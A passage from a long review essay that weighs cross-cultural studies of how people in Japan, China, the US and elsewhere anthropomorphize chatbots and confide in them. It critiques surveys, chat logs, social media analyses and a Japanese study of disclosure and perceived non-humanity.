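| Preferring mental descriptions of the robot | 3.5% | 11.9% |

This is a problem for any comparison that uses one anthropomorphism score. A person in Osaka and a person in Ohio may both accept that a chatbot is interested in the conversation, but the first may not think of it as humanlike, while the second may be treating it as a sort of person. If a questionnaire mixes interest with humanlikeness, equal scores in two countries can reflect different beliefs, and unequal scores can reflect the choice of questions. The mediation analysis also assumes that anthropomorphism is related to enjoyment in much the same way everywhere, which needs to be tested separately in each country.

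Ng, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ExpressionCueLens*, sorted about 3,500 posts on AI companionship from Reddit and the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu into ten categories of humanlike expression. Xiaohongshu users used more expressions of vulnerability and emotion, while Reddit users used more language that placed the AI in time or gave it a body. Ng and colleagues attribute the contrast to both culture and platform norms. Their data can't separate the two, since Xiaohongshu and Reddit users differ in much more than nationality. Still, it may be too simple to say that Chinese users anthropomorphize AI more or less than English-speaking users do.

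Folk and colleagues surveyed people only once, so liking chatbots could also lead people to see them as more human. *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes* tested part of this possibility with 52 participants, who rated AI chatbots after several days of friendly chat and after a period of journaling. Their average anthropomorphism rating was slightly higher after chatting (3.20 against 2.98), but the difference could have been due to chance (p = .078). They also rated chatbots as more alive and lifelike after chatting (3.28 against 3.00, p = .019). Friendly use may therefore slightly change how people see chatbots, and in a country where hundreds of millions have tried one, a small effect on each user could shift the national average.

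Exposure to advanced technology is therefore the main alternative to anthropomorphism as an explanation. Folk and colleagues found that it didn't fully account for the differences in attitudes, but their second study measured it with just one question. If the answers contain random error, adjusting for them removes only part of exposure's influence, and the rest will look like an effect of culture. Logs of which apps people had used, and for how long, would allow a much stronger test.

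People's reactions to an actual chatbot give a different picture of Japan. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) describes a study that recruited 1,100 people in ten countries in 2024, including 100 in Japan and 200 in the United States. Participants chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o for about four minutes in their own language about everyday subjects such as food, then rated it from 1 (completely machinelike) to 5 (completely humanlike). Ratings averaged 3.98 across Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 across the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. On this measure Japan groups with the Western countries, and the divide is closer to one between richer and poorer countries than between East and West.

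The two findings about Japan can both be right. Folk and colleagues asked about technology in general, while Schimmelpfennig and colleagues asked about one chatbot that participants had just used. Someone may attribute a kind of inner life to machines and still find a particular chatbot stilted, especially if it writes less naturally in Japanese than in English. When Schimmelpfennig and colleagues asked participants what had made the chatbot seem human or not, 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% its grasp of their point of view and 23% its speed. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness or a soul, although 75% had rated the chatbot as conscious when given a scale. People may express ideas about a chatbot's inner life on a questionnaire that they rarely have in mind while chatting.

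Schimmelpfennig and colleagues had planned to include a Chinese sample in that comparison, but the programming interface they used to run the model was unavailable in China at the time. Their results therefore can't show whether the Chinese lead over Japan would hold in a real conversation.

### The people who failed the comprehension check

Folk and colleagues excluded participants who failed a comprehension check, which removed about 10% of the Americans, 29% of the Japanese and 34% of the Chinese. These failure rates aren't unusual in online research. Karpus and colleagues lost 19% of the people who logged into their Japanese experiment to comprehension tests, and they put the range in comparable studies at 17% to 52%. But such large differences in failure rates between the countries make their results harder to compare.

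Aronow, Baron and Pinson concluded that excluding people from an experiment after they have seen the material can cause serious bias. Suppose that 100 people in Japan read the version with a chatbot, and that 30 of them find such warmth so implausible in a machine that they report having read a conversation between two people. Excluding them would remove the sceptics and make Japan seem more open to chatbots than it is. If only ten of 100 Americans were excluded for the same reason, the distortion would be smaller there, and part of the difference between the countries would come from the exclusions.

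People may also fail comprehension checks for reasons that have little to do with their attitudes. In an experiment on loneliness by De Freitas and colleagues, 305 of the 601 participants failed the checks, and 74% of those who failed had missed the same question. The researchers suspected that they had confused participants by asking the same loneliness questions before and after a conversation. A question that is clear in English could also become ambiguous in Japanese or Chinese, and people who answer many surveys for small payments may read quickly.

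Folk and colleagues replied by repeating the analysis with everyone included, and they stood by their conclusions. That is the right correction for selective exclusion because it restores the groups that random assignment created. But people who missed the label can't react to it, so including them shrinks the label's apparent effect, most of all where the largest share of people failed the check. If people in all three countries really approved of a bond between two humans exactly one point more than a bond with a chatbot, and those who failed the check had missed the label altogether, the measured gap would still differ between countries with different failure rates.

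| | Failed the check | True gap in approval | Gap with everyone included |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 10% | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Japan | 29% | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| China | 34% | 1.00 | 0.66 |

In this example, Chinese and Japanese respondents would seem to treat chatbots more like people than Americans do, even though the groups' attitudes are identical. This error would favor Folk and colleagues' prediction. Neither analysis is therefore enough by itself, and a finding is most convincing when it appears in both. The enjoyment ratings are less vulnerable to this error because that task had no label for respondents to miss. This is the task in which Japanese respondents differed from Americans.

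### Imagined conversations and real ones

Participants in both of Folk and colleagues' studies predicted how much they would enjoy a conversation, but none of them talked to a chatbot. People's predictions about chatbots can be systematically wrong. In one of De Freitas and colleagues' experiments, participants predicted how they would feel after 15 minutes with a partner, then reported how they did feel. Higher scores on the 100-point scale mean lonelier and less connected.

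| Partner | Predicted | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 36.3 | 32.9 |
| AI chatbot | 43.6 | 34.5 |

Participants predicted a gap of about seven points between talking with a person and talking with a chatbot, but the gap afterwards was less than two. They had underestimated the chatbot and judged the conversation with a stranger roughly correctly (the small change there could be chance). The groups were small, with 46 people paired with a person and 54 with the chatbot, and the chatbot ran on GPT-3, which predates ChatGPT.

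If Americans underestimate chatbots more than people in China or Japan do, the national differences in Folk and colleagues' data would partly reflect how accurate people's guesses are, and might narrow once everyone had tried a good chatbot. Greater familiarity with chatbots in East Asia would produce this pattern even if underlying values were the same. People's guesses still matter, because those who expect little from a chatbot may never try one.

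Enjoying a chat with a chatbot is also weak evidence that it can serve as a friend. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which 296 first-semester university students spent two weeks texting another student, talking to a supportive chatbot called Sam or writing a one-sentence journal entry each day. Students reported less negative mood after talking to Sam than after journaling, but only those who had texted a person were less lonely at the end. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to respond with empathy to a person. De Freitas and colleagues, by contrast, found that a chatbot consistently reduced loneliness over a week, although they measured it immediately before and after each day's conversation. A chatbot may well provide short-term relief without changing how lonely someone feels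 in general. Folk and colleagues' question about enjoyment is closer to measuring short-term relief, so a country could score high on it even if chatbots don't make good companions there.

A second experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues comes closest to testing Japanese reactions in a live conversation. It included 400 people each from Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. Each participant talked to one of four versions of a chatbot. The researchers varied its style by giving some versions a human name, informal language and uneven response times. Separately, they varied its sociability by making some versions warm and empathetic and having them ask follow-up questions. On average across the countries, participants rated the most humanlike version 0.39 points more human than the least humanlike one on the five-point scale. They also wrote more to it, but they didn't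 trust it with more points in a game for real money.

In Brazil, humanlike design made people more inclined to see AI as a friend. In Japan, it had no significant effect on how human the chatbot seemed. Compared with the plainest version, the version with a humanlike style but no added warmth made Japanese participants less inclined to see AI as a friend, less willing to use it again and less trusting. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that people who are used to humanlike machines expect more of them and notice when the humanlike behavior is feigned. Bartneck and colleagues had offered a similar explanation for Japanese attitudes to robots almost two decades earlier.

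The more humanlike design backfired in Japan, although it should have helped if anthropomorphism makes people there more open to chatbots. The experiment doesn't refute Folk and colleagues, because the design didn't reliably make the chatbot seem more human to Japanese participants, and because the conversations were about everyday topics, not friendship. Only about 100 people in Japan tried each version. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also estimated 108 effects across six countries, three humanlike versions and six outcomes, and about five of those would look significant by chance even if the design had no effect. They present the national results as exploratory.

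## What people in Eastern and Western countries want from a chatbot and tell it

Folk and colleagues compared countries by asking people to imagine a conversation with a chatbot. Three studies from 2023 and 2024, none of which included Japan, instead used private messages to a chatbot, a survey about ideal AI, and social media posts. Almost all the messages and posts predate ChatGPT, so newer comparisons are needed to show whether the patterns have lasted.

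### Sad messages to SimSimi

SimSimi, launched in 2002, is a chatbot for small talk that learns its replies from its users. It answers a message by searching a database of 114.6 million user-taught pairs of messages and replies for a suitable response. In *The Potential of Chatbots for Emotional Support and Promoting Mental Well-Being*, Chin, Song and colleagues (2023) worked with the company to study what people told SimSimi about low mood between May 2016 and December 2020. These messages are more direct evidence of how people confide in a chatbot than survey answers are, because people wrote them for their own reasons.

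The researchers received only English sentences that contained one of nine expressions, such as "sad", "depress", "gloomy" or "hate myself". The app inferred each user's country from their device's time zone. Of the 152,783 messages, 96,197 came from India, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines and Thailand, and 56,586 from Canada, the UK and the US.

To compare wording, Chin and colleagues took one random message from each user, 21,156 per group. The Eastern group in this analysis consists only of Malaysia and the Philippines, because India, Indonesia and Thailand had fewer messages. They used software that calculates the percentage of words in a text that belong to a category such as sadness or health. The effect sizes below are calculated from the averages and standard deviations in the paper.

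| Average share of words in a message | Malaysia and the Philippines | Canada, UK and US | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | 28.6% | 28.1% | 0.02 |
| Positive emotion | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.08 |
| Focus on the present | 19.5% | 13.1% | 0.36 |
| Mental health | 1.9% | 3.4% | 0.14 |
| Swearing | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.08 |

Chin and colleagues concluded that Eastern users expressed stronger emotions, while Western users were more likely to raise vulnerable topics such as mental health, death and sex. The differences are statistically significant, but even trivial differences will be with more than 20,000 messages from each group, and the gap in sadness is half a percentage point.

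The researchers selected only messages containing a word like "sad", so the sadness score also depends heavily on message length. "I'm sad" scores 50%, whereas "I'm sad because my friends ignored me" scores 14%, although the second message reveals more. Word choice could also affect the mental health gap. "Depressed" was one of the ten most common words in the Western messages but not in the Eastern ones. The software presumably counts it as a mental health word, so people who write "sad" where others would write "depressed" would seem more reserved about their mental health. The clearest difference is that users in Malaysia and the Philippines wrote more about the present, often with phrases like "right now".

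Chin and colleagues then sorted messages from all eight countries by topic. Four researchers labeled a sample of 1,500 by hand, and the team trained software on those labels to classify the rest.

| Topic | Five Eastern countries | Three Western countries |
|---|---|---|
| Sadness or emptiness | 50.6% | 48.5% |
| Negative thoughts about oneself | 8.7% | 11.4% |
| Trouble with other people | 7.2% | 9.1% |
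| Asking for help or relief | 8.2% | 6.8% |

These gaps are between one and three percentage points, and the software matched the human labels on only about 63% of test messages. The team also trained separate versions for the Eastern and Western messages, which may make different mistakes. The results suggest that Western users wrote slightly more about specific troubles and Eastern users asked for help slightly more often, but neither difference is firmly established.

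Some users wanted practical advice, although SimSimi's makers designed it for entertainment. One asked, "I have depression and anxiety, what should I do about this?" About 18% of messages did not fit any of the main topics. Many of these asked SimSimi why it was sad, told it to cheer up or acted out a scene with stage directions such as "sighs sadly", so a message containing the word "sad" does not always mean that the user is confiding in the bot.

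Chin and colleagues also compared the messages with an earlier analysis of 1,978 tweets. Plain expressions of sadness made up about half of the SimSimi messages but only 7.5% of the tweets, which they interpret as a sign that people are more open with a chatbot. Much of the difference could come from how the texts were collected, though. The study selected chatbot messages that contained words like "sad", while the tweets came from a hashtag that invited people to describe what their depression looked like.

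Unlike surveys, chat logs don't rely on people to remember what they said or admit it to a researcher, and response style doesn't affect them. They also record when people write. Sad messages peaked between 9 and 10 p.m. in Malaysia and the Philippines and between 7 and 8 p.m. in the Western countries, and the Eastern users kept sending them later into the night.

But these logs contain only people who mentioned sadness. Chin and colleagues don't report what share of users in each country mentioned it, so they can compare how people talk to a chatbot when they are sad but not how willing people are to confide in one. They also didn't know users' age or gender. Time zones show where users' phones are but not where the users grew up, and the English-only sample leaves out anyone who confided in Malay, Tagalog or Thai. SimSimi retrieves a reply to each message separately, so people may tell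 it less, or different things, than they would tell a chatbot that can follow a long story.

### Control or connection

Ge and colleagues surveyed people about their ideal AI. They based their prediction on a theory from cultural psychology about how people see themselves in relation to their surroundings. In the independent model, which the theory associates with European Americans, people act on inner goals and try to shape an environment that is mostly a passive background. People with this outlook should want AI to be a tool that stays under control. In the interdependent model, which the theory associates with China, people see themselves as connected to others and to their surroundings, and they adjust to both. They should be more comfortable with AI that takes initiative and has a social role. According to earlier research, African Americans draw on both models, so Ge and colleagues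 expected their answers to fall in between.

This theory differs from explanations based on animism or anthropomorphism, because a person can accept that the environment acts on them without believing that it has a spirit or resembles a human.

In a pilot study, 373 people chose among seven pictures that used arrows of different sizes to show how much a person and the environment influence each other. Chinese respondents gave the environment more influence than European Americans did, averaging 3.62 compared with 4.47 on a scale where 7 means that the person dominates. African Americans averaged 4.20, which was not reliably different from the European American average.

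The main study had 127 European American, 105 African American and 116 Chinese respondents. Each read about one future AI system, which might manage a home, look after people's well-being, help a team, teach, protect wildlife or detect manufacturing errors. They rated from 1 to 5 how important it was to control the system and to feel connected to it, then chose between pairs of descriptions, such as AI with or without feelings.

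| | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| Importance of connection | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |
| Prefer AI that has feelings | 24% | 44% | 82% |
| Prefer AI that also needs care from people | 17% | 31% | 59% |
| Prefer AI that keeps a personal connection | 21% | 36% | 66% |

Chinese respondents rated control moderately lower than European Americans did (d of about 0.5) and connection much higher (d of about 1.2). All three groups rated control above the midpoint, so the Chinese respondents wanted connection as well as control. Response style is unlikely to explain the pattern, since the Chinese ratings were lower on one question and higher on the other, and the choices between descriptions didn't use a rating scale.

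Exposure to AI doesn't explain the differences well either. Chinese respondents said they were the least familiar with AI, and the differences remained after Ge and colleagues adjusted for familiarity, age, gender and income. The Chinese respondents were also younger, better off relative to their country and more often male (70%, against 46% of the European Americans). Attention checks removed 34% of the Chinese respondents and 11% of the European Americans, but including everyone led to the same results.

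It is less certain whether the theory explains the differences. African Americans didn't reliably differ from European Americans in the pilot's measure of how people see themselves and their environment, or in their wish for control, but they cared more about connection with AI. Something other than these views may explain that gap, which is more than 40% as large as the gap between European Americans and Chinese respondents. Including more African Americans in an American sample could therefore move its average noticeably toward the Chinese average.

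The study also provides limited evidence about confiding in chatbots. Only one of the six scenarios involved personal well-being, and Ge and colleagues combined the answers to all six. Feeling connected to a system that detects manufacturing errors is quite different from wanting to tell a chatbot about a divorce. The researchers did not test whether preferences about imagined AI predict how people treat real AI.

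### American and Chinese posts about chatbots

Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Public Perceptions of AI Conversational Agents*, looked for national differences in what people say publicly about chatbots. They collected 753,807 posts by Twitter users in the US and 199,089 posts from Weibo, a similar Chinese platform, dated between July 2017 and January 2023. They searched for general terms such as "chatbot" and for product names, including Siri, Alexa, Replika and XiaoIce. Software then grouped the posts by topic, and researchers sorted the topics into themes. The software found a topic for fewer than half of the posts on each platform, and the percentages below are based only on the posts with a topic.

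| Theme | Twitter (US) | Weibo (China) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for a task, such as setting an alarm | 44.2% | 10.9% |
| Social interaction, such as joking or flirting | 3.7% | 16.8% |
| Experiences and opinions | 17.3% | 34.3% |
| Politics | 2.2% | 0% |

Liu and colleagues concluded that Americans use chatbots mainly as tools, while Chinese users approach them more socially, even when the product is an assistant like Siri. This fits the survey by Ge and colleagues. But Liu and colleagues' evidence comes from posts about chatbots rather than conversations with them. Someone who tweets "Hey Siri set an alarm for 6:30am" is probably joking, since Siri doesn't take instructions on Twitter, and people who tell a chatbot their secrets have good reason not to post about it. The absence of a political theme on Weibo also suggests that censorship, or the habits of each platform's users, affected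 what people posted.

Liu and colleagues also measured attitudes by calculating how closely the language around chatbots resembled words for warmth, competence and positive emotion, on a scale from −2 to 2. Overall, American posts associated chatbots more with warmth (0.90, against 0.22 in Chinese posts) and competence (1.23 against −0.07), while Chinese posts were more positive in emotional tone (0.27 against 0.02). The researchers suggest that Americans may see chatbots as warm and capable, and therefore also as threatening.

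Their breakdown by product type makes this explanation doubtful. They sorted the products into six overlapping groups, such as voice-based chatbots and virtual companions. In American posts, the competence score was negative for all six groups, which is hard to reconcile with an overall score of 1.23. Chinese posts scored higher on warmth for five of the six. Chinese posts had a more positive emotional tone both overall and in every product group, and no other difference was as consistent. This gap was wide for companions (0.79 against 0.15), but each country had only one companion in the data, XiaoIce in China and Replika in the US, so it may be a difference between the two apps.

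Liu and colleagues attribute the Chinese pattern partly to animism, but they also mention the Chinese government's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 and favorable coverage of AI in the country's mainstream media. Discussion of industry trends made up 13.8% of the Weibo posts and had no equivalent theme on Twitter. Official enthusiasm could make public posts more positive without making people more inclined to confide in a chatbot.

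### Conversations and users since 2025

Newer studies cover generative AI, but mostly in different countries. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their ChatGPT histories. The data include 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026 and each person's age and gender. Unlike the SimSimi logs, these histories include everything a person discussed with the chatbot, so researchers can measure the share of personal conversations.

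Software classified each message as asking for information, requesting a task or "expressing" (sharing emotions, statements or reflections). By the end of the period, about a fifth of conversations in every country were mainly expressive. Between people's first three active months and their last three, the expressive share rose by 15.7 percentage points in India and 9.6 in Pakistan.

The share of conversations that are expressive is much less certain than the trend, because human readers agreed with only 35% of the software's "expressing" labels. If the software labels a fifth of conversations this way, about 7% of all conversations are expressive and correctly labeled. Including the expressive conversations it missed raises the estimate to roughly 9%.

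One of the researchers also read 100 expressive conversations from each country. Nearly all combined a disclosure with a request, as when someone in India described a long-distance relationship and then asked whether the age gap was acceptable there. A survey about companionship or emotional support can easily miss this kind of confiding, because the person may think of it as asking a question.

People in India also used English less often when expressing themselves (69% of conversations) than when requesting a task (89%). Most of this difference came from the subjects they discussed, but a smaller gap remained in conversations about emotional struggles and self-worth, where 71% of expressive conversations and 81% of the others were in English. By restricting their study to English, Chin and colleagues may therefore have excluded some of the most personal messages from their Eastern group.

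The donors do paid online tasks and are mostly young, and two-thirds are men. Brazil's donors are older and more often women than India's or Pakistan's, so some of the differences between countries probably reflect who took part.

For Western countries, Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,641 people in seven countries in November 2025 for *From Chatbots to Confidants*. They asked whether people had used an AI chatbot for emotional support, which they defined to include managing stress, processing emotions and personal reflection.

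| Country | Had used AI for emotional support |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 59.0% |
| Spain | 49.0% |
| United States | 31.5% |
| Italy | 29.2% |
| Germany | 24.6% |
| Netherlands | 20.8% |
| France | 20.2% |

The share of users differs by almost 39 points between the highest and lowest countries, but the sampling may have exaggerated the gap. Each country had nearly the same number of users (184 to 200), while the number of non-users ranged from 128 in the UK to 750 in France. This suggests that recruitment continued until each country had about 200 users. If so, the percentages depend on who happened to answer the invitation. AISI's more representative survey put the UK share for the past year at 33%.

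Users in the UK and US rated chatbots' benefits and trustworthiness more highly than users in continental Europe did. Amat-Lefort and colleagues suggest this may be because chatbots work better in English. After adjusting for age, perceived social status, religion and other characteristics, they found that country accounted for only about 4% to 6% of the variation in ratings. They also invited users to share a recent message in which they had sought support. Of the 731 messages shared, 267 were about well-being or relationships, and their subjects, including stress, loneliness and family conflict, were similar across the seven countries.

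### Which countries count as Eastern

In the surveys and posts from 2024, as in Folk and colleagues' results, people in China wanted a more social relationship with AI than Americans did. The SimSimi messages neither confirm nor contradict this, as they include nobody from China and show only small differences between regions. Users in Eastern countries asked for help slightly more often, and users in Western countries talked slightly more about self-doubt and social problems. The difference between China and the United States therefore can't be extended to East and West in general, especially as Japanese respondents in Folk and colleagues' study were less favorable to chatbots than Chinese respondents were.

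Chin and colleagues discuss their findings in terms of East Asian collectivism, the priority people there supposedly give to group harmony over individual expression, although none of their five Eastern countries is in East Asia. Malaysia and the Philippines, which provided all the Eastern data on wording, also differ from each other in language and religion, and the averages would hide any difference between them.

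Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also found differences within Asia, where people in India and Indonesia who talked with GPT-4o rated it as more humanlike than people in Japan and South Korea did. Across the ten countries, these ratings tended to rise with a country's cultural distance from the United States (a correlation of 0.52), but with so few countries this could easily be chance (p = .127).

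Neighboring countries can also differ in what people discuss with chatbots. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's data, the most common subject in Pakistan was translation between Urdu and English, and religious questions were also common. In India the most common subject was health, and religion was not among the top fifteen. Both countries would normally count as Eastern, as would China, where many people use different chatbots.

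## A survey of who confides in AI in Japan

The chat logs and donated histories that researchers have studied so far do not cover Japan, so the evidence on confiding in AI there comes mainly from surveys. Satoru Shibuya, a researcher at Waseda University, compared the respondents to a 2025 survey of 2,400 generative AI users in Japan to try to explain why some of them confide in AI and others don't.

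### Why a machine might be easier to tell

Many researchers have held since the 1990s that people will trust a computer more, and tell it more, if it behaves like a person. Shibuya argues that humanlike behavior can backfire when the subject is embarrassing. People keep things from one another for fear of being judged, and the more a chatbot resembles a person, the more its users may fear its judgment too. Perceived non-humanity, a user's sense that the AI is not a person and so will not judge them, would reduce that fear.

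Since a diary doesn't judge people either, Shibuya adds another factor. People may confide more when the AI's replies seem to follow their reasoning, which Shibuya calls structural similarity. The idea comes from psychologist Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory, which holds that people comparing two things care more about how the parts relate than about surface features. Suppose a woman explains that she wants to leave her job because of her manager but is staying because of her parents. If the reply connects each reason to the right choice, she may feel understood, even though the AI has neither a job nor parents.

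Shibuya used answers that Hakuhodo DY Holdings, an advertising group, had collected online from people aged 18 to 69 as part of a project with 10,000 participants. The company had set quotas to match Japan's population by sex and age. Shibuya had not designed the questionnaire, so testing the theory meant looking for existing questions that came close to each of its ideas.

- **Perceived non-humanity:** people chose, as a reason for using AI, a statement that "I don't have to worry about what they think" because the partner isn't human.
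- **Similar reasoning:** people answered "very much applies" or "somewhat applies" to statements such as "The thought process is similar to mine."
- **Confiding:** people ticked, in a list of 35 statements, the one about having consulted AI on matters they could not tell others.

### The four groups

Sorting people by the first two measures gives four groups.

| Group | People | Had confided | Share | Odds | Odds ratio |
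|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither quality | 1,986 | 176 | 8.9% | 176/1,810 = 0.097 | 1 |
| Similar reasoning only | 262 | 44 | 16.8% | 44/218 = 0.202 | 2.08 |
| Non-humanity only | 91 | 37 | 40.7% | 37/54 = 0.685 | 7.05 |
| Both | 61 | 32 | 52.5% | 32/29 = 1.103 | 11.35 |

The odds ratio is 11.35 (1.103 divided by 0.097, calculated before rounding), with a 95% confidence interval of 6.71 to 19.20. Shibuya describes this as an eleven-fold increase in the likelihood of disclosure, which is easy to misread because the odds are eleven times as high but the share of people who confided is only about six times as high (52.5% against 8.9%).

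The published odds ratios match the raw counts exactly, so they are not adjusted for age or sex. Age matters, since among people who perceived neither quality, 13.3% of those aged 18 to 29 had confided in AI, compared with 6.3% of men in their thirties and forties. But age probably explains little of the overall result, because the odds ratio was still 10.97 in the younger group and 9.40 among the men.

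Most of the difference is associated with perceived non-humanity. Among people who perceived it, 52.5% of those who also perceived similar reasoning had confided, compared with 40.7% of those who did not. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about 15% of the time. Shibuya also describes an apparent synergy between the two qualities, but the counts provide little evidence of one. If each quality multiplied the odds, people who perceived both would have an odds ratio of about 14.6 (7.05 × 2.08), higher than the actual figure. If each added to the share who confided, 48.6% of this group would have confided, close to the actual 52.5%.

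Shibuya also scored depth of disclosure from 0 to 4 by counting how many of four statements people ticked. The statements covered venting emotions, trust, a sense of security, and matters people could not tell others. The average score was 0.30 among people who perceived neither quality, 0.69 for similar reasoning alone, 1.34 for non-humanity alone and 1.95 for both. One of the four statements is also the measure of confiding, so the score partly repeats the earlier result, but the pattern holds without it, with averages of about 0.21, 0.52, 0.93 and 1.43. However, trusting an AI and feeling secure with it aren't the same as telling it something, and the four answers are only loosely related (their reliability is 0.66, and researchers usually want at least 0.70).

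### What the odds ratio hides

Of the 289 people who had confided in AI, 176, or about 61%, perceived neither quality, and only 32 were in the top group. This is compatible with the large odds ratio because the group that perceived neither quality was far larger, so more of its members had confided even though the rate was 8.9%, compared with 52.5% in the top group. Only 152 of the 2,400 users, about 6%, gave the AI's non-humanity as a reason for using it. Perceived non-humanity is therefore a good clue to who will confide, but most people who confided did not perceive it, at least as the questionnaire measured it.

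One explanation is that people who confide in chatbots may mostly want quick answers. Japan's Consumer Commission, in *Survey Results on the Use of Generative AI* (2026), asked 1,038 chatbot users in Japan why they took their questions to a chatbot. Almost 59% said it was more efficient than looking things up themselves, and 40% liked getting answers whenever they wanted. About 24% said the matter was hard to discuss with people, and this share was more than 30 points higher among those who had asked about their friends or family.

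Alternatively, the measure may have missed people. A user could believe that AI won't judge them without seeing this as a reason for using it, and Shibuya's method would put that user among those who perceived neither quality. The Consumer Commission's 24% is about four times Shibuya's 6%. The surveys had different samples, and a matter can be hard to raise with people for reasons other than fear of judgment, but the gap suggests that the number who qualify depends heavily on the wording.

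The wording also makes the result partly circular. People who say they use AI because they don't have to worry about what it thinks have probably already told it something that would otherwise worry them. The questionnaire can't identify people who believe that AI won't judge them but use it only for tasks such as spreadsheets, and these would be the informative cases. Respondents who tend to tick many boxes would also be more likely to be counted both as perceiving AI's non-humanity and as confiding in it, whatever they think of AI.

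Some subgroup results are based on very few people. Shibuya suggests that the pattern is relatively strong among men in their thirties and forties, whose social roles may make it hard to open up. But the odds ratio for these men, 9.40, is lower than the ratio for the whole sample. Of the men in this group who perceived both qualities, 38.9% had confided, probably seven out of eighteen.

Shibuya acknowledges many of these problems and calls the study exploratory. Participants were surveyed only once, so the study can't rule out that confiding a lot in an AI led people to see its reasoning as more like their own. The measures came from questions written for another purpose. The top group was small, as was the number of older people who fitted the theory. All the participants were generative AI users in Japan, and Shibuya recommends comparative research on whether the pattern holds in other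 cultures.

The sample may also soon be out of date. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications reports in *Individuals' Use of AI* that the share of people in Japan who had used generative AI rose from 26.7% in its 2024 survey to 58.8% in its 2025 survey. People who started later may well be less enthusiastic and use AI for different things.

### Do people confide because AI doesn't judge?

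A stronger test would measure people's beliefs about AI separately from their reasons for using it. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. In their study, 1,894 people recalled a recent emotional experience, rated how an AI and a human listener would respond to it, and chose which they would rather tell. On average, participants expected the human to be more judgmental (d = 0.71) but also more emotionally supportive (d = 0.43).

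These averages combine people who chose the AI, who thought it much less judgmental than a human, with people who chose the human, who saw little difference. Expected judgment predicted the choice almost as well as expected support did. This supports Shibuya's idea with a better measure, although people might also adjust their beliefs to fit their preference. Shi and colleagues varied the order of the choice and belief questions between studies to reduce this problem.

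Other evidence suggests the opposite. In *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026) asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation with a doctor in person, a doctor online or a chatbot. The script was the same in each case and ended with the question "Do you ever see or hear things that others don't?"

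| Average rating | Doctor in person | Doctor online | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to disclose | 4.78 | 4.23 | 3.85 |
| Feeling less constrained | 4.76 | 4.52 | 4.44 |

People were less willing to confide in the chatbot than in the in-person doctor (d = 0.59), and they felt no less constrained with it. The difference between the chatbot and the online doctor could have been due to chance. That comparison is also hard to interpret because many people in the online group thought they had been talking to a machine. Alsaad and colleagues suggest that when the stakes are high, distrust of AI outweighs any relief at not being judged.

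The results may differ from Shibuya's survey because the medical experiment compared a chatbot with a doctor, who has a duty of confidentiality and can offer treatment. A colleague or a mother-in-law has no such duty and may remember the conversation for years. Participants in the experiment also had no choice about whom they imagined talking to, whereas Shibuya counted people who had chosen to tell AI something they couldn't tell others. Those people are the most likely to find a chatbot easier to confide in.

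### How much people in Japan tell one another

If fear of judgment drives people to AI, it matters whether this fear is stronger in Japan. Psychologists have long found that people in East Asia disclose less about themselves than Westerners do. In *Relational Mobility Explains Between- and Within-Culture Differences in Self-Disclosure to Close Friends*, Schug, Yuki and Maddux (2010) proposed that the difference comes from relational mobility, or how easily people can form new relationships and leave old ones.

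In one study, 74 students in northern Japan and 93 in the American Midwest reported how likely they would be to tell their closest friend and closest family member five things, including their biggest secret, greatest failure and most embarrassing experience.

| Average | Japan | US |
|---|---|---|
| Would tell closest friend (1 to 5) | 3.46 | 4.15 |
| Would tell closest family member (1 to 5) | 2.80 | 3.61 |
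| Relational mobility (1 to 6) | 3.79 | 4.41 |

Relational mobility accounted for about half of the difference between the countries in what students would tell a friend, and the rest was small enough to be due to chance. In a second study of 94 Japanese students, those who had recently met more new people were also somewhat more likely to confide in their closest friend. But relational mobility can't fully explain Japanese reserve, because it was unrelated to what students told their families, where the gap between the countries was just as wide.

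One of two reasons Schug and colleagues give for why low mobility might discourage confiding is that friendships that are hard to leave last without much effort, so people gain less from sharing secrets to prove their commitment. In *Friends Share Personal Details to Strengthen Relationships in United States*, from the Association for Psychological Science, Schug says that Japanese people look at Americans and think, "Why are they telling me so much about themselves?" By that reasoning, people who see little point in telling a friend their secrets may see little point in telling a chatbot either.

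The second reason is that if new friends are hard to find, sharing a secret that damages your reputation could leave you isolated for a long time. A chatbot can't exclude anyone from a circle of friends. If this reason is right, chatbots should appeal most to people whose relationships are hardest to replace, which would include more people in Japan than in the United States. Schug and colleagues tested only the first reason. They found that students who disclosed more did so partly to strengthen their relationships, and left the fear of damaging relationships to future research.

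It is uncertain whether either account applies to Japan as a whole, because the students came from Hokkaido, which some researchers consider unusually individualistic for Japan, and they reported what they would do rather than what they had done. The wider pattern has more support, since Thomson et al. (2018), in *Relational mobility predicts social behaviors in 39 countries*, found more self-disclosure in societies with higher relational mobility. But Jia and Ando (2023), in *The relationship between relational mobility and intimacy in friendships*, found no difference between Japanese and Chinese students in relational mobility or in how intimate their friendships were. Relational mobility therefore seems unlikely to explain why Chinese respondents were keener on chatbots than Japanese respondents in Folk and colleagues' study.

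### Is AI more attractive where people are reserved?

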